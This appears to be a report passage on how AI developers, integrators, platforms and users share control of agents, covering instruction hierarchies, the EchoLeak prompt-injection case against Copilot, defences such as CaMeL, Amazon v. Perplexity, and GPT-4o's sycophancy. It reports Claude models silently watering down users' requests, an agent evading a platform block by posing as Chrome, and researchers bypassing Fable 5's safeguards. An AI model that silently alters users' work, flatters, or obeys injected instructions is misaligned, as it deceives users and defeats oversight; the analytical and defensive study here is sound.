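| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, attachments, and the model's own earlier messages | An order on a web page |

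OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The new edition organises its guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI describes its own role as setting boundaries within which integrators direct their applications and users direct the work (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Most rules are still defaults that users and integrators can change (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

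Two of the changes affect agents in particular. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of the three main sources of risk. It has also moved the duty to limit side effects, such as deleted files or unplanned spending, from root to user level, so others can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the second change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise.

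OpenAI uses a ranking because letting the model judge what would be best for everyone would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level", according to its *our approach to the model spec*. A ranking can't cover everything, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models also need good judgement for situations their instructions do not address. The new edition tries to limit that judgement. For example, a model may point out that a user might regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually think as a decision the user has already made.

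Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude acts for Anthropic, operators and users, and gives them trust in roughly, though not strictly, that order. Claude should treat an operator's instructions much as a new employee treats those of a reasonably trusted employer, following them without being told the reason as long as there is plausibly a legitimate one. For example, an airline might instruct its assistant not to discuss the weather, which seems odd at first, but customers could take its remarks as a forecast of delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's document sets out rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue.

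Neither company gives fetched material any authority of its own. Under the constitution, Claude should treat the presence of an instruction in an email as a fact to consider when working out what its user wants. The Model Spec is similar but discusses exceptions more, because people often want an agent to follow what it reads. For example, a programmer who asks for a new feature expects the agent to follow the project's instruction files. Under the 2025 edition, the model should therefore ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ask about any that could have serious side effects. A file in the project directory deserves more trust than a stray one in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

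Authority can also be partial. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant has instructions to adapt its style to a customer's saved preferences but to ignore anything in them that would affect substance. The preferences include instructions to thank the customer for shopping there and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. If the customer requests free shipping, the correct response is to refuse and then thank the customer.

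### When a shop and its customer want different things

In another example in the 2025 Model Spec, a shop called Acme has told its assistant not to bring up other shops and, if a customer asks about them, to steer the conversation back to Acme's products without disparaging anyone. If a customer asks whether the assistant can sell them a competitor's product, it should say no and offer to describe Acme's similar products.

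Suppose the customer then asks whether another shop sells the same kettle for less. Both documents allow the assistant to decline to compare prices, since a shop may restrict its assistant to its own goods, as it may a human sales clerk. The constitution also requires Claude to always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. The customer may still pay more for the kettle, but they know that the assistant hasn't compared prices.

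Suppose Acme instructs the assistant to say that nobody sells the kettle for less, when the assistant has found a cheaper offer. The constitution lets operators limit and adjust what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against those users. Claude should not deceive users in ways that damage their interests, so it should refuse to tell this lie. It also should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or help with clearly illegal acts against users, such as collecting their data without permission. It should refer users to emergency services when a life is at risk.

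The Model Spec reaches the same result less directly. False claims about prices are illegal in many countries, and OpenAI's rule on complying with the law outranks anything the integrator writes. The Spec's privacy rule is also at root level, so Acme could not have the assistant expose the customer's private information either. But the 2025 edition is more lenient towards integrators on openness. OpenAI promises users of its own consumer products transparency about the important rules governing the model, but only encourages other companies to offer the same. It expects integrators who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to be less competitive. That seems optimistic, because a customer who can't see the rules has no reason to go to a competitor.

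The customer also has some control, but only within what Acme allows. They can ask for shorter answers or a different language, but they can't remove Acme's restrictions by telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a student can't use the same tactic to make a maths tutor give them the solution.

### Whether models follow the ranking

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and researchers have tested how far models fall short of following such rankings.

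*Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) gave six models simple tasks with two conflicting formatting demands, such as answering entirely in capitals and entirely in lower case. One demand was in the system prompt, where integrators put their instructions, and the other was in the user's message. A program checked which one the answer satisfied. The system prompt's demand was meant to take priority, but even the best model followed it less than half the time. Models also favoured certain kinds of demand wherever they appeared, so whether they followed an integrator's instruction depended partly on what it asked for.

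Those models are long out of date, and the conflicts were harmless. But the ranking is supposed to determine which instruction a model follows, even where it might be reasonable to give lower case to a user who asks for it.

Later models do much better after specific training. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes one method. Each training task contained a rule that a short program could check, and an attacking model wrote lower-ranked messages to try to make the model being trained break it. This training raised the average score of GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, from 84.1% to 94.1% on 16 tests of whether a model follows the ranking.

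A score of 94% is probably good enough for ordinary disagreements between a shop and its customers. It is less reassuring against an attacker, who can try again. If each attempt independently had a 6% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the score is an average over very different tests.

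Anthropic writes that there is no rigorous standard way to compare how well agents resist hostile instructions, and that each company tests its own systems with its own methods.

A model may also fail to follow an instruction that nothing else in its input contradicts. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a personnel policy, and counted how often each model weakened or changed what the user had asked for without flagging it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. On legal tasks, the rate was 70.8% for the two Claude models and 19.9% for the others.

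AlShikh co-founded Writer, which competes with Anthropic in selling AI to businesses, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. A careful lawyer might have recommended some of the changes, but the models made them silently. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open when it declines part of a task and should not present a watered-down result as the full one. So on these requests the models often broke their developer's written rules as well as the user's instructions.

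When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes over four turns, the model admitted in 75.4% of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. Like the "confession" at PocketOS, such an admission is weak evidence of why the model acted that way. Users can see the change only by checking the draft against their original request, and those who delegate drafting to save time are probably the least likely to do that.

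### An email that Copilot could mistake for an order

*Prompt injection* means putting text in material an agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that is searching a user's inbox and finds an email telling it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, which a vulnerable model might do. Each additional source an agent reads gives attackers another place to put instructions, and each additional tool increases what they can do through the agent.

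Aim Labs, a security research group, found a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the mail, files and chats that the employee is allowed to read, and adds relevant passages to the text it gives the model. These passages can come from emails sent from outside the company. Aim Labs showed that a specially written email could make the model pick out confidential material from that text and leak it outside the company, even if the employee did nothing more than use Copilot as usual.

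Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers that spring and disclosed it in June, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The company said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak therefore shows what could have happened, unlike the PocketOS deletion, which did happen.

Few people, if any, could have noticed an attack in time. The employee saw their own question and Copilot's answer, and may never have opened the email. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen heard both of the conflicting commands, but the employee would not have known there was a second one. The employer's administrators had decided which files the employee could read, and those permissions worked correctly throughout. The administrators might have found traces in the logs afterwards if they had known what to look for. OpenAI had trained the model, but Microsoft ran it, so OpenAI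 could not see a particular customer's mail.

That leaves Microsoft, which built Copilot, ran the mail service and file storage, and hosted the model. In this report's terms, it was both the integrator and the platform, and it operated the model in place of the developer. It also had filters meant to catch injected instructions, but Aim Labs' email got past them.

The control gap was almost entirely inside one company. Each part of the system did something reasonable on its own. A mail service should accept messages from strangers, a search tool should find relevant passages that the employee is allowed to read, and the model should use what it receives. But the system placed no extra limits on what the model could do after it read a passage written by a stranger.

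The repair was easier because one company held most of the roles. Microsoft could change its servers without asking customers to do anything, whereas PocketOS could not add a delay to Railway's API. But Microsoft's customers could not have closed the gap themselves. They could only have restricted what Copilot could read or switched it off, and they did not know they had a reason to do either.

### The confused deputy

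Computer scientists knew about this kind of problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. Administrators had given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

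Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two parties and could not identify which authority it was using. It had its own permission to write statistics and the customer's request to write debugging output. The operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, so the result was wrong even though each check was correct.

Copilot was in much the same position. It could read confidential files because it had the employee's access, which the sender of the email lacked. When the model followed the email, it used the employee's authority to carry out the sender's instructions. The AI version is harder to fix in one respect, because Copilot's model had to determine from the text itself whether a sentence was an instruction, whereas the compiler received the file name through a channel meant for the customer's choices.

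Hardy's remedy was to tie authority to the request. A customer who wanted debugging output in a certain file would give the compiler a *capability*, a token that both identifies the file and carries the customer's right to write to it. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it. The compiler would not need to work out whose authority applied, so it could not choose the wrong one.

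### Keeping commands apart from data

Most defences against prompt injection try to make the model less likely to follow injected instructions, or to filter out hostile text before the model reads it. Both help against known attacks. But in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Many of these defences had originally shown attack success rates near zero, because their designers had tested them against fixed sets of attacks.

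In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) took an approach closer to Hardy's. They assume that an attacker may fool any model that reads untrusted text, so their system, CaMeL, limits what such a model can affect.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Anna's address in her latest email and send her the agenda for a meeting. One model sees only this request, never the email. It writes a short program that finds the latest email from Anna, extracts an address from it, fetches the agenda and sends the agenda to that address. A second model reads the email and returns the address, but it has no tools and cannot add steps to the program. If the email contains an order to forward the user's other messages, the assistant does not forward them, because the program has no step for that.

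An attacker who controls the email could still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each piece of data came from and who is allowed to read it. Before any action with consequences, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The policy might allow a confidential document to be sent only to people who already have access to it. The attacker's address would fail this check, and the system would stop or ask the user.

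CaMeL enforces the ranking of sources with ordinary software instead of relying on how well a model has learned it. The user's request determines the steps, and fetched text can only fill in values. In the terms of *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, this moves a rule from the model's side of the boundary to the software's side, where text in an email cannot override it.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat while reading text that may contain attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, up from 67% for an earlier version, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also processes nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent, because several models and checks share the work.

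That trade-off seems fair for an assistant with access to a whole company's files, but it may not be for someone who wants help planning a holiday. If only one integrator adopted the defence, its product would be slower and more expensive than its competitors'.

The guarantee also depends on somebody, usually the integrator, writing sensible policies. A policy that lets any document go to any address protects nothing. When a policy requires the user's approval, the user may give it out of habit. CaMeL also does not protect against false information in an email. If a supplier's message gives false delivery dates, the assistant can summarise them faithfully, and the employee may act on them.

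CaMeL's design suits some tasks badly because their steps depend on what the agent reads. A user may ask an assistant to do whatever a manager's email requests, or to fix a program by following the error messages as they appear. The planning model cannot write those steps before seeing the text. The Model Spec relies on the model's judgement to handle this kind of delegated authority, but CaMeL gets its security by leaving little room for judgement.

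The difficulty is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since almost every click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had a trusted model write a complete plan, with branches for the situations the agent might meet, before the agent saw any screen. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, agents built this way kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence. An attacker could not add a step to the plan, but could still change what the screen showed so that the agent took the wrong branch.

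## Amazon v. Perplexity: who enters a website when an agent does the clicking

An agent that can operate a screen can shop at any online store its user can open, including stores that don't want agents, such as Amazon. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an assistant that entered customers' Amazon accounts and placed orders for them. The shopper is the user, Perplexity the integrator and Amazon the platform. All three could affect what the assistant bought, but the lawsuit depended on which of them had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

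### How the assistant shops

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that carries out tasks on web pages. Suppose a shopper who is logged in to Amazon asks it for a kettle under 40 dollars. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary of the case by the law firm Cooley, the assistant takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction, such as to type "kettle" into the search box. The browser on the shopper's computer follows the instruction and sends the search to Amazon. Amazon returns the results, the assistant takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats.

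The shopper's computer is therefore connected to both companies, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon. Amazon receives a series of ordinary requests from the customer's own computer. Perplexity says that login details stay on that computer (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). The screenshots do leave it, though, and a screenshot of an account page may include an address or past orders.

The shopper sets the goal, and Perplexity's servers work out nearly every step towards it. The appeals court wrote that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on the user for direction and on Perplexity's servers for instructions (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*).

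### From a warning letter to the appeals court

The companies had argued about agents before. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive on 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had once agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies settled on terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's assistant operating in its store and presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. According to PPC Land, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon blocked the assistant that month and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get past the block.

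Amazon sued on 4 November in a federal court in northern California under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep the assistant out of customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. Perplexity had asked her to make Amazon post a bond of at least a billion dollars, but she found too little evidence to put a figure on Perplexity's losses, as The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit* reported. She delayed the order for a week. Before the week ended, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspended the order (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)), so the ban never took effect.

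Three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction on 4 August. On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). These decisions concern only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the lawsuit went back to the lower court.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. The appeals court ruled on the record it had, so proof that the assistant works differently from what that record showed could reopen the question of who accessed what.

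### Two courts, two questions

Chesney's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The CFAA forbids anyone to access a protected computer intentionally and without authorisation, and to obtain information from it.
2. Through the assistant, Perplexity enters customers' accounts on Amazon's computers.
3. The customers have agreed to this, but Amazon has refused.
4. A customer's permission does not replace authorisation from the company that owns the computers.
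5. Perplexity is therefore probably breaking the law.

The fourth premise comes from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that sent messages through Facebook with its users' permission, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The judges compared it to a person who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box but may not enter the bank because the bank has banned them. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, points out that the judges concentrated on authorisation and assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's servers.

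The Ninth Circuit examined that assumption in Perplexity's case. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and to access a computer means to enter it.
2. "Whoever" means a person, which includes a company but not software. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
3. The user's computer communicates with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers do not.
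4. The person who enters Amazon's computers is therefore the user, with the assistant's help.
5. Since Perplexity has not accessed them, it does not matter whether Amazon had authorised it to.

The second premise, that the assistant is a tool, doesn't establish whose tool it is, since either a company or a shopper could be using it. A firm that used a script to break into a server could hardly defend itself by saying that the script is not a person. The third premise, about the path of the traffic, is the one that clears Perplexity.

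It also allowed the judges to distinguish *Power Ventures* without overruling it. Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, whereas Perplexity's instructions pass through the shopper's machine. The judges found a closer match in a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. Comet's assistant is more active, but neither company's servers contacted the platform directly.

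The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's interpretation might make criminals of people who use an assistant to shop.

ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the appeals court considered whose technology accesses Amazon's computers and did not address whether Perplexity had authorisation. Chesney's fourth premise therefore still stands, so if a court finds that an AI company has itself entered a website, its users' permission may still not protect it.

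The disagreement about her second premise is closer than the result suggests. The Ninth Circuit in effect treats Perplexity as someone who tells a shopper over the phone which shelf to go to, and who therefore has not entered the shop. But the shopper hears each instruction and can ignore it, while Comet's instructions go straight to the browser, which carries them out even though the user may not be watching.

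### Moving the browser to a data centre

If Perplexity moved Comet's browser from the shopper's computer to its own data centre and changed nothing else, the shopper would type the same request, see the same pages and still be able to stop the assistant at any moment. The same servers would choose the same clicks. But a machine belonging to Perplexity would send the requests to Amazon, so the Ninth Circuit's third premise would be false. Cooley and Ropes & Gray warn AI companies that such a design carries more legal risk.

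Meta released an agent built much like this in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent that has its own browser and runs on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud for each user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), the user can watch the browser and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

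| | Comet, as the court described it | The same agent in Perplexity's data centre | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | User | User | User, though Muse also makes suggestions |
| Whose systems choose the next click? | Perplexity's | Perplexity's | Meta's |
| Whose machine contacts the shop? | User's | Perplexity's | Meta's |
| Where are the login details? | On the user's device, according to Perplexity | Probably in the data centre | In secure storage in Meta's cloud |
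| Who "accesses" the shop under the CFAA? | User | Unsettled, perhaps Perplexity | Unsettled, perhaps Meta |

The first two rows describe who directs the agent, and they are the same for Comet wherever its browser runs. Only the lower rows change, and the legal answer may change with them. The mismatch between user control and legal risk is greater for Muse. Meta says Muse asks before every purchase and gives users a full record of what it has done and plans to do. A careful Muse user may well have more control over a purchase than a Comet user, yet under this ruling Meta has more reason than Perplexity to worry about the CFAA.

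The location of the browser does affect some kinds of control. A company that holds the login details can lose them to a thief or keep an agent running after the user has closed their laptop. Meta has also added a second agent, Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, so Meta can stop a request before it reaches a website. The platform gains some control too, because requests from a company's data centre are usually easier to recognise than requests from customers' homes. This may be how Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, although it complains that Muse doesn't identify itself.

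The judges left open whether factors other than the traffic path could matter. On Cooley's reading, an AI company's greater control over its agent might also support a finding that the company itself accessed a website. It is unclear how much control would be enough, since Perplexity's servers already determine the clicks.

Copyright law has handled a similar move differently. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, cites the *Cablevision* case in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Cablevision's customers recorded television programmes on equipment that the company ran, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. A court that applied this reasoning to a cloud browser might find that the shopper still accesses Amazon. Goldman also cites a 2007 case that supports the opposite conclusion,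 in which Ticketmaster won against RMG. Ticket brokers bought up scarce tickets with RMG's software, and, as Goldman understands the facts, RMG passed their requests through its own internet addresses.

It makes some sense to base an anti-hacking law on whose machine entered a website. That is easier to establish than who directed the machine, and it keeps ordinary users and toolmakers away from criminal charges. But it makes legal access a poor measure of control. Under the ruling, the shopper is the one who entered Amazon, even though the shopper did not choose the clicks.

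### What Amazon and its critics want to protect

Amazon's concern about security is reasonable in principle. An agent in a logged-in account can see private information and spend money. It also reads product descriptions and reviews written by strangers, any of which could contain a prompt injection. If the agent looks like Chrome, Amazon can't apply extra checks to it. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing on the evidence it had.

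Amazon also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges considered this argument weak and abstract. Stronger evidence would be a comparison of what Comet's users and customers who shopped for themselves paid, and how often each group returned purchases. Amazon could collect this evidence only if it could reliably identify Comet's orders, and Perplexity had made them harder to identify.

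The company's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared agents like Muse to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. The comparison fits a service that takes orders under its own name better than it fits Comet, which works inside the customer's existing Amazon account.

Perplexity replied that Amazon would rather show people advertisements and sponsored results than let them shop quickly. Amazon has an obvious commercial interest in the dispute, and it is also developing its own shopping agents, Rufus and Buy For Me (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity has a commercial interest too, because a company whose assistant chooses a product can influence which shop sells it.

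Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity for reasons that have little to do with shopping. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a joint brief, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed another with Mozilla and others. The Knight Institute's summary of its brief, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, warns that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. Reporters and researchers also use software that automates visits to websites, often to study companies that don't want the scrutiny.

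Jake Karr, a lawyer at the Knight Institute, called the ruling "a win for user control". It is a win for the user's choice of tools, which matters because a shop may tell its own assistant not to mention competitors, and a customer can avoid that restriction by bringing a different one. The ruling doesn't help the customer see why that assistant picked one kettle over another, or whether Perplexity had an interest in the choice. The judges also seem to have had choice of tools in mind, since Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

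### Contract, tort and agents that act on their own

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for what its assistant does. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

A website can win a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, was not accessing them without authorisation. LinkedIn then pursued hiQ for breaking LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon may find it harder to use its terms against an AI company, because it is Amazon's customers who accept those terms when they open an account.

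Amazon has already cited that contract to its customers. When it blocked Muse, people who had sent the agent shopping saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had refused. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse can't see them. Both statements could be true, because Meta stores the credentials where the agent can use them without reading them.

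Treating the user as the one who accesses a website therefore puts the user at risk. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. A shop would probably hesitate to sue its own customers, but it can close their accounts. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has already announced that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. Shoppers could lose their accounts even though they may not know that the terms forbid agents and have no part in deciding whether an agent identifies itself.

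The ruling is also hard to apply to agents that start tasks on their own. Meta advertises that Muse keeps working after people close the app and turns long-term goals into plans. Suppose such an agent decides to check a shop its user has never heard of. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the software cannot be the one accessing the shop. A court would have to attribute the access to either the user, who did not know about the visit, or the company, which did not order it, even though the law requires the access to be intentional.

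### How a shopper's authority can reach the shop

Much of this dispute arises because Amazon's servers received valid requests from a logged-in customer, with no reliable sign of whether a person or an agent was clicking or what the customer had asked for. Several techniques can supply part of the missing information.

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is the *user-agent string*, a line of text sent with each page request that identifies the browser. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. The string is also easy to fake, because any program can send the same text as Chrome. A stronger method is for the agent's operator to sign each request with a secret key, so that the shop can check the signature with a matching public key. The shop then knows whose agent it is dealing with, but not whether the customer agreed to the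 purchase. Either method would let a shop ask for extra confirmation before an agent places a large order, but would also let it block every agent that competes with its own. That risk makes Perplexity's reluctance understandable, though presenting the assistant as Chrome is harder to defend.

*Delegated authorisation* records the customer's permission with the shop. Many websites already do this with a standard called OAuth. The assistant sends the customer to the shop's login page, which lists the access the assistant has requested. If the customer agrees, the shop issues an access token that permits only stated actions, such as reading past orders but not placing new ones. The assistant never needs the password. Each time the assistant uses the token, the shop can check which application holds it, what it permits and whether it has expired. Either the shop or the customer can cancel it.

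The shop, however, decides which permissions exist and which assistants may apply for them. Badly designed permissions can be dangerous, as PocketOS learned from a token that could delete a database. Amazon could also use such a system to admit agents that shop only in its store and refuse those that compare prices elsewhere. A valid token for placing orders also does not show that the customer wanted a particular order.

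*Signed payment mandates*, such as those in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, address that last problem. If the shopper is present, they approve a specific basket and price, and their device signs the approval. If they want the agent to buy later without them, they sign conditions instead, such as "a kettle, at most 40 dollars, by Friday". The shop or the payment company can check that the signature is genuine, that nobody has changed the terms since, and that the order satisfies them. If a malicious product page tricked the agent into ordering a television, the order would fail this check.

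The agent would pass if it ordered a poor kettle for 39 dollars, because a mandate holds it only to what the shopper wrote down. A shopper who approves baskets out of habit will also sign bad ones. Muse has more limited protection at checkout. It uses a one-time card from the payment company Stripe, which hides the shopper's real card number but doesn't show the shop what the shopper asked for. Even if a mandate let Amazon verify that a customer wanted the kettle, Amazon could still refuse to sell it to an agent.

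## Changed and withdrawn models: control held by developers and governments

While Amazon can keep an agent out of its own shop, a model developer can change how agents behave in every shop, or withdraw the model they run on, without intervening in any particular task. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

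### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

In spring 2025, ChatGPT ran a custom version of GPT-4o that had received five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. It first trains the model on good example answers. Then it gives the model prompts, scores the answers with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the model's behaviour for every user.

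The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an invented example, the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher overall (0.77 to 0.63) if the main signal has 90% of the weight, but the flattering answer does (0.72 to 0.68) if that weight falls to 60%. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

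OpenAI found that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that it supported delusions.

OpenAI had some warning. The update did well on its standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, yet none of its pre-launch tests measured it. It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem, and a model trained to win approval would be expected to score well on them.

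The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was both integrator and model developer here, and changing the system prompt, the integrator's tool, was faster than restoring the earlier model, the developer's.

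Users could do much less. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but each saw only their own conversations. The company had not announced the change because it expected the effect to be subtle, so it was hard for users to tell whether the model had changed or their idea was unusually good. They could write custom instructions asking for blunter answers, press thumbs-down or complain publicly. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a way for users to return to the earlier version. Someone who enjoyed the flattery had no reason to do any of this, and their thumbs-up would have counted in favour of the flattery.

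Other companies' products were probably unaffected if they ran a different version of GPT-4o. An integrator whose product used the flattering version could have added instructions against flattery, but could not have restored the old model.

OpenAI has since promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to announce even subtle updates. Users and integrators would then at least know when to look for a change.

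### An order to withdraw two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company had received a government order that day to cut off access for all foreign nationals.

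The order was a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

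Products built on Fable 5 lost access to it the same day. GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept the other Claude models available. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)).

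It is hard to believe that losing access to a model was "existential" when the model had been public for three days and Anthropic's older models remained available. Legion's better argument is that its contract did not protect it. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion did not blame Anthropic in its complaint, because Anthropic "took no independent action" and complied under threat of enforcement.

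Commerce allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, and GitHub restored it to Copilot that day, according to a company post reproduced by traeai. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer.

### The government's reasons and its critics

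The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In its letter, the Commerce Department cited its power to control emerging technologies and an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. According to InfoQ (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release.

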